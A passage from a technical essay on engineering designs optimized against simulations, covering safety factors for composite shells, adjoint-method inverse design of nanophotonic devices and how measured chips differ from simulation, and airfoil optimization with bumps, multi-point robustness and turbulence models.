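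The old factors may still be conservative enough. NASA also cites work by Almroth, who found plain composite cylinders less sensitive to imperfections than metal ones. In a 1970 comparison, every composite cylinder tested up to then had failed above the load predicted by a method only slightly less conservative than the metal factor. Modern manufacturing also leaves smaller flaws than the methods used to make the shells in NASA's original tests. But these extra margins are accidental, and few of the tests were on shells that an optimizer had pushed to the limit of the rule.

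Stating the margin as a probability makes its purpose clearer, but very small probabilities depend heavily on assumptions. Assuming normal distributions, reducing the failure probability in the earlier example to one in a million requires a β of about 4.75, so strength must average 2.19 times the mean load. If the difference between strength and load instead follows a heavier-tailed distribution, Student's t with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation, the failure probability at β = 2.0 rises only from 2.3 to 2.5 per cent. At β = 4.75 it rises from one in a million to about 830 in a million.

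An engineer could not reliably tell these two distributions apart with a hundred tests, and seldom has that many for one kind of shell. An optimizer may also tend to select designs for which the assumed distribution is too optimistic, just as it tends to select designs that the simulator overrates. Muller and Schmid expected engineers to use reliability methods more often, but thought these methods might have limited application to airframes. They thought engineers would still need some safety factor because it covers many contingencies. A fixed factor does not depend on the shape of the distribution's tail, but it also gives no failure probability.

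Designers can also look for shells that need less margin. Ning and Pellegrino (2013), in *Imperfection-Insensitive Axially Loaded Cylindrical Shells*, replaced the circular cross-section of a cylinder with a wavy one and used an evolutionary method to adjust the waves. They scored each candidate both as a perfect shell and as one with an imperfection based on its critical buckling mode, so a shell that was strong only when perfect gained no advantage. They then built optimized shells from composite material, measured their flaws and loaded them until they buckled.

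The tests confirmed that the wavy shells were insensitive to imperfections. Ning and Pellegrino also found them more efficient for their mass than most stiffened cylinders, and even than a perfect circular cylinder. The shells were optimized for flaws shaped like buckling modes. Real flaws seldom have that shape, but the shells also tolerated the flaws left by manufacturing. Shells made in other factories or from other materials may have different flaws, which engineers would need to test for separately.

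## Nanophotonic devices designed by the adjoint method and then measured

In optical chips, too, much of the gap between simulation and measurement seems to come from manufacturing. These chips carry infrared light along waveguides, typically silicon strips about 500 nanometres wide surrounded by glass. Other components split the light between several waveguides, send each wavelength to its own output, or sort light by polarization or by mode (the pattern it forms across the waveguide). Engineers traditionally built these components from familiar shapes and tuned a few dimensions by hand. They worked, but even basic ones could be tens or hundreds of micrometres long.

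In inverse design, the engineer specifies the light that should leave each output and divides a region, which may be only a few micrometres across, into small cells. An optimizer then chooses the material in each cell. The finished device often looks like an irregular patch of islands and holes, and its designers may find it hard to explain why it works.

Engineers state insertion loss and crosstalk in decibels (dB). An insertion loss of 1 dB means that 79 per cent of the light gets through, and 3 dB means that half does. Crosstalk is light that reaches the wrong output. At −10 dB it is a tenth of the input, and at −20 dB it is a hundredth. Bandwidth is the range of wavelengths over which the device works.

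### One extra simulation for any number of variables

Let p be the list of material variables, E the electric field in every cell and b the light source. For one wavelength, the solver finds the field from

A(p) E = b,

which is the first section's matrix equation with different letters. The score F(E) might be the power in one output. To improve it, the optimizer needs to know how F changes with each variable p_i. The source does not depend on the material, so differentiating both sides gives

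(∂A/∂p_i) E + A (∂E/∂p_i) = 0.

Solving for the change in the field and applying the chain rule gives

dF/dp_i = −(∂F/∂E) A⁻¹ (∂A/∂p_i) E.

If the computer works through the right-hand side from right to left, it has to solve a system with the matrix A once for every variable. But the first part, (∂F/∂E) A⁻¹, is the same for all of them. The computer can calculate it once, by solving

Aᵀ λ = (∂F/∂E)ᵀ,

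and then get every component of the gradient from

dF/dp_i = −λᵀ (∂A/∂p_i) E.

The whole gradient therefore costs one forward solve for E and one adjoint solve for λ, plus some cheap multiplication. Schul and colleagues describe the adjoint solve as a simulation in which light enters the device backwards from the desired output. If p_i is the permittivity of cell i, the formula reduces to ω²λ_iE_i, so a change of material matters most where the forward and backward fields are both strong. (Optical fields are complex numbers, so for a real score such as power, engineers take twice the real part.)

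The one-cell example from the first section gives a quick check. With ω²p = 0.5, the field is 2. If the score is the field itself, λ is also 2, and the gradient with respect to ω²p is 2 × 2 = 4. Raising ω²p by 0.01 should raise the field by about 0.04. The exact increase is 0.041. Near resonance, at ω²p = 0.99, the gradient is 100 × 100 = 10,000.

The adjoint method saves a lot of computation even for a small device. The three-way power splitter in *Fabrication-constrained nanophotonic inverse design* measures 3.8 by 2.5 micrometres. Its optimizer took 18 steps, with two simulations per step at each of six wavelengths, or 216 simulations in about two hours. The device's footprint covers about 5,900 of the solver's 40-nanometre cells. Changing each cell separately would take more than 35,000 simulations for a single step, or about two weeks on the same computer.

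### From grey material to a shape a factory can make

As with stiff structures, the optimizer usually starts with grey cells, which here have a permittivity between those of the two real materials. In *Integrated Silicon Nitride Devices via Inverse Design*, Pita Ruiz, Dalvand and Ménard (2025) turned such grey patterns into three working devices. For each device they tried three uniform starting materials: nitride, glass and a material halfway between. The halfway material gave the best results for two devices, and nitride did for the third.

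Next they removed the grey with a filter and an increasingly steep projection. The score can worsen sharply when the projection steepens, so they ran extra steps to improve it again. Finally they added explicit limits on the smallest feature size, which was 160 nanometres for two of the devices. One optimization step took between 15 minutes and five and a half hours.

Other designers switch to adjusting the boundaries once they have a rough black-and-white pattern. In *Fabrication-constrained nanophotonic inverse design*, the edge of the silicon lies where a smooth function φ(x, y) equals zero, so holes can merge or split as φ changes. After each gradient step, the program rounds off any edge that curves too tightly and removes narrow gaps and bridges. It keeps the step only if the score is still better after these repairs. Because the repairs come before this check, a gain that depends on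 a detail that can't be fabricated disappears before the optimizer can build on it.

### Why the solver leaves little to exploit

The steady-field calculation and the limit on transmitted light, described earlier, rule out the runaway errors that made Sims's swimmers fast. Small errors in the material data also do little harm. When Pita Ruiz and colleagues changed nitride's refractive index by 1 per cent in simulation, the channels of their wavelength demultiplexer moved by 8 to 10 nanometres, but peak transmission improved slightly. Such an error would therefore retune this device but not make a bad design look good.

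With 40-nanometre cells, grid error in the standard scheme makes the wavelength in silicon about 1.4 per cent too short, which could move a device's working wavelength by ten nanometres or more. Halving the cell size reduces the error to about 0.3 per cent, so simulating the finished design again on a finer grid reveals it. *From Fabrication Disorder to Quantum-Protocol Yield in Inverse-Designed Silicon Photonic Beam Splitters* (2026) includes such a check for each optimized device. Grid error can make a design look better or worse than it is, whereas the stiffness error behind checkerboards always makes it look better.

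The square cells of a simulation grid turn a curved edge into a staircase, which can misplace the edge by up to half a cell, or 20 nanometres on a 40-nanometre grid. Solvers often reduce this error by giving cells on the edge an average of the two materials' permittivities.

Two-dimensional simulations give an optimizer more to exploit. To save time, they treat the pattern as infinitely tall, so no light can escape from the plane of the chip. But *Experimental demonstration of robust nanophotonic devices optimized by topological inverse design* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that in three-dimensional simulations of one device, most of the lost light escaped upwards or downwards. A two-dimensional optimization would not penalize shapes that scatter light out of the chip. Zhang and colleagues developed their method in two dimensions, but used three-dimensional simulations to design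 the devices they built.

The sensitivity of resonant designs, described in the first section, depends on how sharp the resonance is. A resonance with quality factor Q has a bandwidth of about its wavelength divided by Q. At 1,550 nanometres, a Q of 1,000 gives a bandwidth of only 1.55 nanometres, so a resonance that shifts by a few nanometres in the built device would miss the intended wavelength. The same shift would hardly affect a splitter that works across 100 nanometres.

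### Broadband devices and wavelength filters

Devices that work over a wide band have transferred well. The three-way splitter was designed to be at least 95 per cent efficient from 1,400 to 1,700 nanometres. The four measured copies had an average loss of 0.64 dB across that range, so about 86 per cent of the light got through. The loss was slightly higher than in simulation and the spectrum had shifted, but the copies behaved almost identically to one another.

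The team made that splitter with an electron beam, which draws fine detail but is too slow for mass production. Commercial factories, called foundries, print patterns with ultraviolet light at a lower resolution. *Inverse-designed photonics for semiconductor foundries* describes one earlier attempt to make inverse-designed devices in a foundry, the only one its authors knew of. Those devices agreed poorly with simulation because the fabricated structures differed significantly from the designs. The paper reports measurements of four kinds of device from its own foundry run, on three dies (pieces of a silicon wafer).

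The foundry's three-way splitter lost 0.4 dB and divided the power to within 4.4 per cent. A device that separates two modes lost less than 1.0 dB, with crosstalk below −15.6 dB from 1,500 to 1,600 nanometres. These results closely matched the simulations. However, the measurement uncertainty was ±0.6 dB, more than the splitter's measured loss, so the exact losses are uncertain.

A coupler that splits light equally between two outputs also had a low loss, 0.5 dB over a 45-nanometre band. But the designers had centred it on 1,545 nanometres, and the built devices worked around 1,505. If the band was centred on 1,505, it ended at about 1,528 and did not include the wavelength the coupler was designed for.

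Wavelength filters tolerate such shifts less well. The foundry run included a demultiplexer that sends light at 1,500, 1,540 and 1,580 nanometres to separate outputs. All three channels were clearly visible in the measurements, but two lost about 3 dB, or half their light. Crosstalk was higher than in simulation, reaching −8.3 dB, or about 15 per cent, in the worst channel. The other three devices were each scored on an average over six wavelengths from 1,400 to 1,700 nanometres, which favours designs that tolerate small errors in size. A demultiplexer can't benefit as much from averaging because it has to respond differently to nearby wavelengths.

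Cheung, Gadepalli and colleagues, in *Inverse-designed CWDM demultiplexer operated in O-band*, measured a four-channel demultiplexer with channels 20 nanometres apart on 34 chips from a commercial foundry. Averaged over the chips, the worst loss in each channel was between 2 and 3.3 dB, and the worst crosstalk was between −19 and −26 dB. The wavelengths were off by 4.2 nanometres on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.67 nanometres.

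Such consistency shows that the foundry can reproduce the device, but it doesn't show that the simulation was right. One channel had much more crosstalk than predicted, and it differed from the simulation in the same way on all 34 chips. Either a solver error or a foundry that always etched slightly too much could have caused this. The consistency is still useful because engineers can correct a constant shift in the next production run and use small heaters to tune out the rest.

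### Telling factory errors from solver errors

Fabrication distorts a design in several ways. Over-etching removes too much material, which narrows every solid feature. Printing with ultraviolet light rounds off corners and can fill small gaps. Maxwell's equations still describe the distorted device, so an engineer who knows its real shape should be able to simulate it and reproduce the measured result.

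Zhang and colleagues tested this by deliberately introducing errors. They made two versions of each of three demultiplexer designs, one with every edge moved out by 10 nanometres and one with every edge moved in by the same amount, and measured how far each channel's wavelength shifted between the two. Each design had three channels, which gave nine comparisons with simulation. In eight of them, the predicted and measured shifts agreed to within 2 nanometres, on shifts of 20 to 40 nanometres. In the ninth, the solver predicted a shift of 50 nanometres and the measured shift was 60. The solver therefore accurately predicted the effect of a known change in shape on designs that an optimizer had chosen.

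Pita Ruiz and colleagues worked back from measurements to a probable error. Their silicon nitride demultiplexer behaved as if over-etching had removed about 14 nanometres from its sides. The table compares the simulated design, the same design with this over-etching, and the average of three built copies. It also includes their polarization splitter, which has one output for each polarization.

| Device and quantity | Simulated as drawn | Simulated with over-etching | Measured |
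|---|---|---|---|
| Demultiplexer, channel 1 loss | 0.9 dB at 1,530 nm | 1.8 dB at 1,511 nm | 1.7 dB at 1,511 nm |
| Demultiplexer, channel 2 loss | 0.7 dB at 1,550 nm | 0.9 dB at 1,531 nm | 1.3 dB at 1,531 nm |
| Demultiplexer, channel 3 loss | 0.5 dB at 1,570 nm | 1.0 dB at 1,551 nm | 1.0 dB at 1,551 nm |
| Demultiplexer, channel 4 loss | 0.7 dB at 1,590 nm | 0.9 dB at 1,571 nm | 1.0 dB at 1,571 nm |
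| Polarization splitter, loss | 0.3 and 0.3 dB | 0.6 and 0.5 dB | 0.8 and 0.9 dB |
| Polarization splitter, crosstalk | −20.1 and −25.8 dB | −17.2 and −21.3 dB | −15.5 and −15.3 dB |

Adjusting a single number, the amount of over-etching, accounts for the positions of all four demultiplexer channels and most of the extra loss. A lower refractive index would also move the channels to shorter wavelengths, but in simulation it did not increase the peak losses, whereas the measured losses were higher. Over-etching is therefore the better explanation, even though Pita Ruiz and colleagues inferred its size from the optical results.

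The device has low measured losses and separates wavelengths about as efficiently as the simulator predicted, but in a system with fixed lasers it would send most wavelengths to the wrong output. Its channels shifted by almost exactly the spacing between them, so light at 1,550 nanometres would leave mainly through the output meant for 1,570.

Over-etching explains less of the polarization splitter's performance, accounting for at most about half of the extra loss. In the output with the lower predicted crosstalk, simulated unwanted light rose from 0.26 per cent of the input as drawn to 0.74 per cent with over-etching, but the measured value was 3 per cent. Crosstalk is hard to predict because a dark output requires waves to cancel almost perfectly, and a small error in any of them leaves some light. The third nitride device, which combines five modes in one waveguide, had simulated losses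 of 0.9 to 1.3 dB and measured losses of 1.0 to 2.3 dB. Its loss stayed nearly constant across the measured band.

The location of an error matters as much as its size. In *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) filled in areas of the same size, about 0.03 square micrometres, at different places in a two-channel demultiplexer. At 1,550 nanometres, the change added 0.3 dB of loss when made in a region they expected to be insensitive and 3.7 dB when made in the worst of three sensitive regions. *End-to-End Physical Design Automation Flow for Yield-Optimized Inverse-Designed Large-Scale Electronic-Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2026) similarly notes that a fabricated pattern can match the design in almost every pixel and still perform badly, so a low average error can be misleading.

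Park and colleagues' measurements also differ from their simulations in ways the paper doesn't fully explain. They conclude that the built devices preserved the order of sensitivity predicted by simulation. This is true at 1,310 nanometres, but at 1,550 one of the supposedly sensitive regions lost slightly less than the insensitive one. Before any changes, the device lost 2.9 dB at 1,310 nanometres, where the simulator had predicted 0.34, so 51 per cent of the light got through instead of 92 per cent. Park and colleagues mention mismatched coupling and variation across the chip as sources of a small offset, but the offset here is large.

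Some fabrication errors improve a device. Zhang and colleagues also built a duplexer, which separates light near 1,310 nanometres from light near 1,550. One version had crosstalk of up to −16.8 dB in simulation but −23.5 and −26.1 dB when measured. They attribute the improvement to over-etching, because their simulations showed that some changes in size reduce crosstalk.

### Remedies and their measured benefit

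The simplest remedy is to forbid features that the factory can't reproduce. For the 2019 foundry devices, three of the designs had to have gaps of at least 90 nanometres, and every curve had to meet a minimum radius. The splitter and the demultiplexer performed about as well as earlier versions made with an electron beam, even though the foundry process is coarser. But the study did not include the same devices built without the limits, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Three of the four designs also needed waivers from the foundry's own rules on minimum width or spacing. Cheung and colleagues later met every rule by using a program that generates only permitted shapes.

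Zhang and colleagues did measure a benefit from a different constraint, which rewarded designs that keep light inside the silicon, where it has less contact with the edges and so is less sensitive to their exact position. They optimized the duplexer from 15 random starting points with and without this reward. Moving the edges from 10 nanometres too far out to 10 nanometres too far in shifted the measured spectra by an average of 100 nanometres without the reward and 66 nanometres with it.

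More protection can increase crosstalk. In the three-channel demultiplexer, a stronger reward reduced the measured shifts from 36–60 nanometres to about 20, but crosstalk rose from −19.1 to −11.5 dB, or from about 1 to 7 per cent of the light. Loss changed little.

Designers can also apply robust optimization, usually by scoring each design as drawn, over-etched and under-etched, which roughly triples the number of simulations. Schul and colleagues point out that this method assumes all three versions have the same holes and islands, whereas real fabrication may close a small hole completely. Simulating random fabrication errors after the optimization takes less computation, but it only reveals that a design is fragile and doesn't improve it. *From Fabrication Disorder to Quantum-Protocol Yield in Inverse-Designed Silicon Photonic Beam Splitters* uses this approach with four kinds of error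 to estimate what share of the splitters would be good enough for quantum experiments.

### Putting the factory inside the loop

If engineers have a model of how the factory distorts a pattern, they can score the distorted pattern instead of the drawing. Write g(p) for the shape the factory is expected to produce from drawing p. The chain rule gives

dF/dp = (dF/dg) × (dg/dp),

so the adjoint method supplies the first factor as before, and the model of the factory supplies the second.

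*Fabrication-Aware Inverse Design With Shape Optimization For Photonic Integrated Circuits* (Khan, Hammood and colleagues, 2024) studied a converter that joins an ordinary waveguide to one made of a row of very small silicon blocks. An ordinary optimizer found a design with a predicted loss of 0.034 dB, but the predicted loss rose to 0.836 dB when the design was passed through a model of ultraviolet printing. After the first few steps, the optimizer kept improving the ideal shape, while the printed shape in the printing model stopped getting better. The later improvements were therefore false, even though the solver may have simulated every shape correctly.

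When the optimization included the printing model, the predicted loss after printing was 0.111 dB. Khan and colleagues built both designs and measured average losses of 1.321 dB for the ordinary converter and 0.611 dB for the new one. They report an improvement of 0.61 dB, but these averages differ by 0.71 dB, close to the 0.73 dB that the simulations predicted. Both devices lost about 0.5 dB more than predicted, so this error cancels in the comparison.

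In this test, however, Khan and colleagues used their printing model to distort the drawings and then made the distorted shapes with an electron beam, instead of using an ultraviolet foundry. The experiment shows that the method works if the printing model is correct, but it doesn't test the model. In a separate trial, they modeled the electron-beam process and made the devices with that actual process. The new converter reduced the loss from 0.081 to 0.033 dB. A simple Y-shaped splitter with smooth edges did not improve, because the electron beam already reproduced it well.

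To calibrate a simulation, an engineer adjusts quantities such as edge position or etch depth until the simulated spectrum matches the measured one, and can use adjoint gradients to adjust many of them at once. *Measurement Calibration*, a tutorial from Flexcompute, which sells an optical solver, demonstrates this on a simulated measurement with added noise. The only unknown is an error in width, which the method estimates as 19.8 nanometres when the true value is 20. But when Zhang and colleagues compared electron-microscope images of real devices with the design drawings, they found that the error varied within a single device, so one number could not describe it fully.

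A physical device can also be optimized without a simulator. *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design* (2026) did this while monitoring the device's output light. This avoids both solver error and fabrication error, but the score still relies on a model. The experimenters could not measure absolute power in each mode, so they estimated losses from the pattern of light, assuming flat wavefronts. They warn that the true losses may be higher.

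### Networks trained on measured light

A neural network trained on measured rather than simulated spectra can account for fabrication errors that nobody has modelled. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) did this in *Reality-Infused Deep Learning for Angle-resolved Quasi-optical Fourier Surfaces* for silver-coated gratings, which reflect different colours depending on the angle of the light. In one randomly chosen example with light arriving at an angle, a conventional simulation got the wavelength, shape and sharpness of the resonances wrong. The network agreed with measurements to 99.79 per cent, by the team's own measure, and was about 900 times as fast as the simulation.

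The training set contained more than 25,000 spectra, but they came from only four gratings, according to Asia Research News' *Teaching AI to design optical surfaces using real-world imperfections*. Most of the variety therefore came from the angle of the light. When Chen and colleagues used the network to target a resonance at 700 or 1,000 nanometres, they could produce it by tilting an existing sample. These tests support the network's predictions for new angles on known gratings, but four examples give it little basis for predicting the spectrum of a new shape. An optimizer free to choose shapes would soon leave the measured range.

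Chen told Laser Focus World in *‘Reality-infused’ neural networks may revolutionize design of nanophotonics* that collecting enough data was the hardest part of the project. The group hopes to extend the method to optical chips. That would probably require many more physical samples, because the angle of incoming light can't be freely varied in a waveguide.

### Whether the published devices are a fair sample

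Researchers choose which designs to build as well as which results to publish. *Fabrication-constrained nanophotonic inverse design* presents four designs, but the researchers built only the three-way splitter, which had the gentlest curves. Members of the same group later had all four kinds of device made in a foundry, where the splitter had the lowest loss and the demultiplexer the highest. The earlier article therefore included a measured result only for the easiest case.

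Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence because they plotted the measurements for all 15 of their duplexers. The optimizations began from different random patterns, but the measured spectra were broadly similar within the intended bands, so the main result was probably not a lucky design. However, all 15 duplexers were versions of one broadband device, and a set of narrowband filters might have varied more. The 34 chips that Cheung and colleagues measured all carried the same design, so they can't show how often a new design works.

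Selection can also make inverse design look worse than it is. Researchers who propose a remedy need an ordinary design that performs badly for comparison, and may look for one with very small features. Khan and colleagues chose their converter partly because it depends on the smallest features a factory can make, and it gained far more from the remedy than the Y-shaped splitter did. The losses in such comparisons are no more typical than the results of the best published devices. Estimating the true success rate would require a foundry or research group to publish the predicted and measured scores of every design on a production run, including the ones it would normally discard.

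## Airfoils and wings optimized against flow simulations

Light in a chip and small deflections of a beam obey linear equations once the shape is fixed, but airflow around a wing does not. Doubling the speed of the air can change the pattern of the flow as well as its speed, by moving where the flow becomes turbulent or creating a shock wave, an abrupt rise in pressure that forms where air moving faster than sound slows down. Engineers have nevertheless optimized wing shapes in simulation since the 1970s, mostly working on airfoils, the cross-sections of wings.

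Engineers measure an airfoil's lift and drag with coefficients, which remove the effects of wing size, airspeed and air density. A drag coefficient of 0.0001 is one drag count. *Optimization and Experimental Characterization of Leading Edge Tubercles in Transonic Flow* (Levert-Beaulieu, 2019) notes that saving one count can let an airliner carry about 200 pounds more payload. A simulator error of a few counts therefore matters.

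### One bump for each sampled condition

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve an airfoil he had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. The optimizer could add waves of different lengths to the surface. With no limits on the geometry, it soon produced an airfoil too thin to exist. Drela then minimized drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25 while fixing the thickness at two points, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the moment that tends to twist the wing.

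With 40 free variables, drag fell by about 16 per cent. (Drela's text reports a 13 per cent reduction, from 0.0994 to 0.0836, but those figures differ by 15.9 per cent, and the axis of his plot shows that they should be 0.00994 and 0.00836.) When he calculated the drag at other lift coefficients, he found a benefit only in a narrow range around 1.25. Outside that range the new airfoil had more drag than the old one, and the range shrank as he gave the optimizer more variables.

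The cause was a bump that the optimizer had added to the wing's surface. On a slow aircraft, the air next to the front of the wing flows in smooth layers. Partway back it leaves the surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches, enclosing a bubble of nearly still air. The mixing where it reattaches adds drag. The bump filled this bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed a larger bubble. At higher lift, the air became turbulent well ahead of the bump, which increased friction and caused a stall.

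Drela next minimized a weighted average of the drag at two lift coefficients, 1.0 and 1.5. The optimized shape needed 60 variables to converge and had two bumps, one at each position of the bubble. With six lift coefficients between 0.8 and 1.6, it needed 90 variables and had six bumps. Each increase in the number of lift coefficients reduced the drag penalty between them. Drela thought the six-bump airfoil was slightly better than his original over the lower part of the lift range, but difficult to build.

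The same thing happened near the speed of sound, with a shock wave in place of the bubble. At Mach 0.74, an optimizer with 40 variables removed the shock from a standard test airfoil and cut its drag coefficient by 37 per cent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112. But drag was considerably higher than the original airfoil's at lower Mach numbers, and it rose steeply just above 0.74. Optimizing at two Mach numbers produced two bumps, while using four, from 0.68 to 0.76, produced an airfoil that Drela considered an attractive improvement, although slight bumps remained at all four shock positions.

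Drela blamed the problem he had set. The optimizer had correctly found a shape with low drag at the sampled conditions, but the overall gain was false because the score ignored the conditions between them, where a wing spends most of its flight. If the simulator was right about the bumps, the low drag at the sampled conditions would be real, and the airfoils would not be exploits in the strict sense. However, Drela reports only calculations for the bumpy airfoils, so a real bubble might not settle on the bumps as neatly as the simulated one.

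Repairing the score took trial and error too. In the transonic case, Drela first held the airfoil's thickness constant at one point, and the optimizer thinned the rest of the region that holds the wing's main structural box. He replaced this rule with a limit on the strain across the whole box. The optimizer then hollowed out the lower surface just in front of the box, where the limit did not apply. Drela concluded that designing an airfoil with an optimizer is still trial and error, but the engineer repeatedly revises the optimization problem instead of the shape.

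### Why more variables need more conditions

A simple example shows how extra conditions discourage bumps. Suppose a bump lowers drag by 10 units at one flight condition and raises it by 2 units at every other. If the score adds up the drag at n conditions, including the one where the bump helps, the bump changes it by

2(n − 1) − 10.

The optimizer adds the bump with two conditions, because the total falls by 8, but leaves it out with seven, because the total rises by 2. But more shape variables allow narrower bumps, which may do less harm at other conditions and so still lower the total when the engineer samples more conditions. Drela therefore suggested that the number of sampled conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of variables.

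Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, proved a version of this. Suppose the shape has m variables and the score is a weighted sum of the drag at r Mach numbers. Let d₁, …, dᵣ be the gradients of the drag at those Mach numbers. At the optimum, no small change improves the score, so

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wᵣdᵣ = 0.

Any change of shape that is perpendicular to all but one of these gradients must therefore be perpendicular to the last one too. If r is no larger than m, the remaining r − 1 gradients cannot span the m-dimensional design space, so at least one such direction exists. A move of size t in that direction changes the drag at every sampled Mach number only in proportion to t². At some other Mach number, the move will usually change the drag in proportion to t, and the engineer can choose the sign of t that reduces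 it. With a move of size 0.01 and constants near one, drag falls by about 0.01 at the unsampled condition and rises by at most about 0.0001 at each sampled one.

So the optimizer has missed an improvement that has almost no drawback, and avoiding this takes at least m + 1 conditions. With 20 variables and four Mach numbers, there are at least 17 independent directions of this kind. The proof does not establish how large the missed improvement is, or that m + 1 conditions are enough.

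The amount of computation is a serious obstacle, since every condition needs its own flow simulation at every step. Li and colleagues report an explanation by Huyse and Lewis that suggests a remedy requiring less computation. The engineer wants to minimize the average drag over the whole range of speeds, which is an integral, but the optimizer minimizes a sum over a few sampled speeds instead. The sum approximates the integral accurately when drag varies smoothly with speed, as it does for ordinary airfoils. The optimizer makes it inaccurate by creating a dip in drag at each sampled speed, much as a checkerboard makes an otherwise adequate grid inaccurate. Huyse and Lewis changed the sampled speeds at random before each step, so a bump on the airfoil that helped in one step was likely to do harm in the next.

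Li and colleagues kept the sampled Mach numbers fixed and changed how the optimizer chooses each step. It looks for the smallest change of shape that would reduce drag by about the same percentage at every sampled Mach number. They tested this on an airfoil with 20 variables, in runs that sampled three, four or eight Mach numbers from 0.7 to 0.8. The three resulting airfoils differed by less than 3 per cent, though each differed from the starting shape by about 25 per cent. The number of sampled points therefore hardly affected the result, even though all three runs used far fewer than the 21 that the theorem requires for fixed weights.

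The small changes of shape probably explain much of this success. *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, by Padula and Li, reports some runs that dropped the requirement that drag fall at every sampled point, but kept the modest target for each step and the smallest change of shape that met it. All the airfoils were still smooth and had lower drag over the whole range, which Padula and Li checked at 24 Mach numbers. Moving the sampled points at random made very little difference. An optimizer that starts from a sensible airfoil and changes it no more than necessary may stop before it reaches the bumpy optimum.

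Both studies left friction out of their flow equations to save time, so they are good evidence about the search methods but weak evidence about how much drag a real airfoil would have.

### What a turbulence model assumes

Friction slows the air near a wing's surface and forms a thin boundary layer, which on most aircraft is largely turbulent. Its eddies range from about the thickness of the layer down to a small fraction of a millimetre. Simulating all of them would take far too long for an optimizer that needs hundreds of runs, so engineers usually solve the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations, which describe only the average flow.

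Let u be the speed of the air along the surface and v its speed away from the surface. Split each into an average and a fluctuation, u = U + u′ and v = V + v′. The fluctuations average to zero, but their product need not:

average of uv = UV + average of u′v′.

Suppose u alternates between 12 and 8 while v alternates between −1 and 1. Their averages, U and V, are 10 and 0, so UV is zero. But uv alternates between −12 and 8, which averages −2, because the eddies bring fast air towards the surface and take slow air away from it. This transport of momentum acts on the average flow like an extra stress, called the Reynolds stress. The averaging is exact, but it leaves more unknowns than equations, so engineers need a turbulence model to estimate this stress.

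Most models assume that eddies behave like additional viscosity. If y is the distance from the surface, this means

−(average of u′v′) = ν_t × dU/dy,

where ν_t is the eddy viscosity. The Spalart–Allmaras model calculates ν_t from a single extra quantity. The flow carries this quantity along, rotation in the average flow produces it, and the presence of a wall destroys it. The k-ω model uses two quantities, the energy k of the fluctuations and a rate ω at which they lose it, and sets ν_t = k/ω. Researchers chose the constants in these models largely to match simple flows, such as wakes and the boundary layer on a flat plate.

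These assumptions are reasonable when the air follows the surface and conditions change gradually, because the eddies then stay roughly in balance with the local flow. They fail around separation, which happens when air moving towards higher pressure slows down so much near the surface that it leaves it. The eddies take time to adjust, so the stress depends on conditions upstream as well as on the local velocity gradient. Beyond the separation point, large unsteady eddies form that do not behave much like extra viscosity. A model can therefore put separation in the wrong place or miss it.

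*Robust aerodynamic shape optimization* (He, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes RANS simulations as reliable for wings at cruise, where the flow separates little or not at all, and inaccurate when separation is massive. It argues that this inaccuracy does little harm when the aim is to minimize drag, because separation causes drag and the optimizer therefore moves away from the flows that the model predicts badly. As evidence it cites Lyu and colleagues, who started from random wing shapes with separated flow and arrived every time at a smooth wing without separation. At the start, the simulator only had to be accurate enough to point the search in the right direction.

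That is a good reason to expect cruise wings to transfer, but it doesn't apply to every aerodynamic score. An optimizer that maximizes lift at low speed moves designs towards flow separation, because lift usually keeps rising until shortly before the wing stalls. If the simulator predicts separation too late, it overestimates the lift of designs just past the real limit, and the optimizer will tend to choose one of them.

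Suppose several teams use different solvers to optimize the position of a flap, the panel that extends from the back of a wing for take-off and landing. If the solvers predict that the air separates from the surface at different places, the teams will probably arrive at different flap positions, and the simulations alone cannot show which is best.

The teams could restrict the search to positions where the air stays attached. This may rule out some good positions, but the simulators are more accurate for those that remain. The teams could also check each design in the other solvers, although two solvers with the same turbulence model could give the same wrong answer. A wind-tunnel test of the winning design would avoid this problem because it doesn't use a turbulence model.

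### Gradients through a turbulence model

The adjoint method also works for nonlinear equations. For a shape x, the solver finds a flow q that satisfies

R(q, x) = 0,

where R lists the imbalance of mass, momentum and energy in every cell. The adjoint calculation then treats small changes around that flow as linear, so the matrix ∂R/∂q takes the place of the matrix A in the optical problem. He and colleagues consider gradient-based search with the adjoint the only feasible choice beyond about 100 variables.

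Differentiating the program is the difficult part, because a modern flow solver contains many steps that depend on one another. Wu and colleagues used a tool called Tapenade to generate the derivative code automatically from their solver's source code, which keeps the two consistent.

Turbulence models add equations that are particularly awkward to differentiate, so engineers often freeze the turbulence. The flow simulation still updates the eddy viscosity for each new shape, but the gradient calculation treats it as a constant. For example, suppose the drag is

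D = (x − 1)² + ν, where ν = 0.4x.

The true derivative is 2(x − 1) + 0.4, which is zero at x = 0.8, where the drag is 0.36. If the engineer freezes ν, the derivative is only 2(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1, where the drag is 0.40. An optimizer that starts at x = 1.5 and follows this second derivative will stop at x = 1, even though a slightly smaller x would lower the drag.

When He and colleagues froze the turbulence in their gradient calculation, their optimizer stopped too early on a transonic airfoil, so they differentiated the turbulence model as well. Like other gradient errors, this shortcut reduces the design's performance but cannot create an exploit by itself.

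With the full gradient and 40 variables, drag fell from about 198 counts to 110, a reduction of 88.5. Recalculating the starting and finished airfoils on a grid with four times as many cells gave a reduction of 85.5 counts, about 97 per cent as large. However, any error in the turbulence model would affect the results on both grids.

The optimizer should also not be able to adjust the shape too finely. When He and colleagues increased the number of variables to 160, the optimization failed because the variables controlled details too small for the grid to resolve. They recommend spacing the control points at least four times as far apart as the grid points on the surface. Like the filters that prevent checkerboards in stiff structures, this rule excludes shapes that the simulator cannot model accurately.

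### Designs that look worse in another solver

Leaving out some of the physics can be more dangerous than using a coarse grid. One standard test problem, which ignores friction, is to reduce the drag of a symmetric airfoil at Mach 0.85 without making it thinner anywhere. Using 50 variables, one group's optimizer reduced the drag from 470 counts to 7.6, the lowest value in a comparison with ten other published results.

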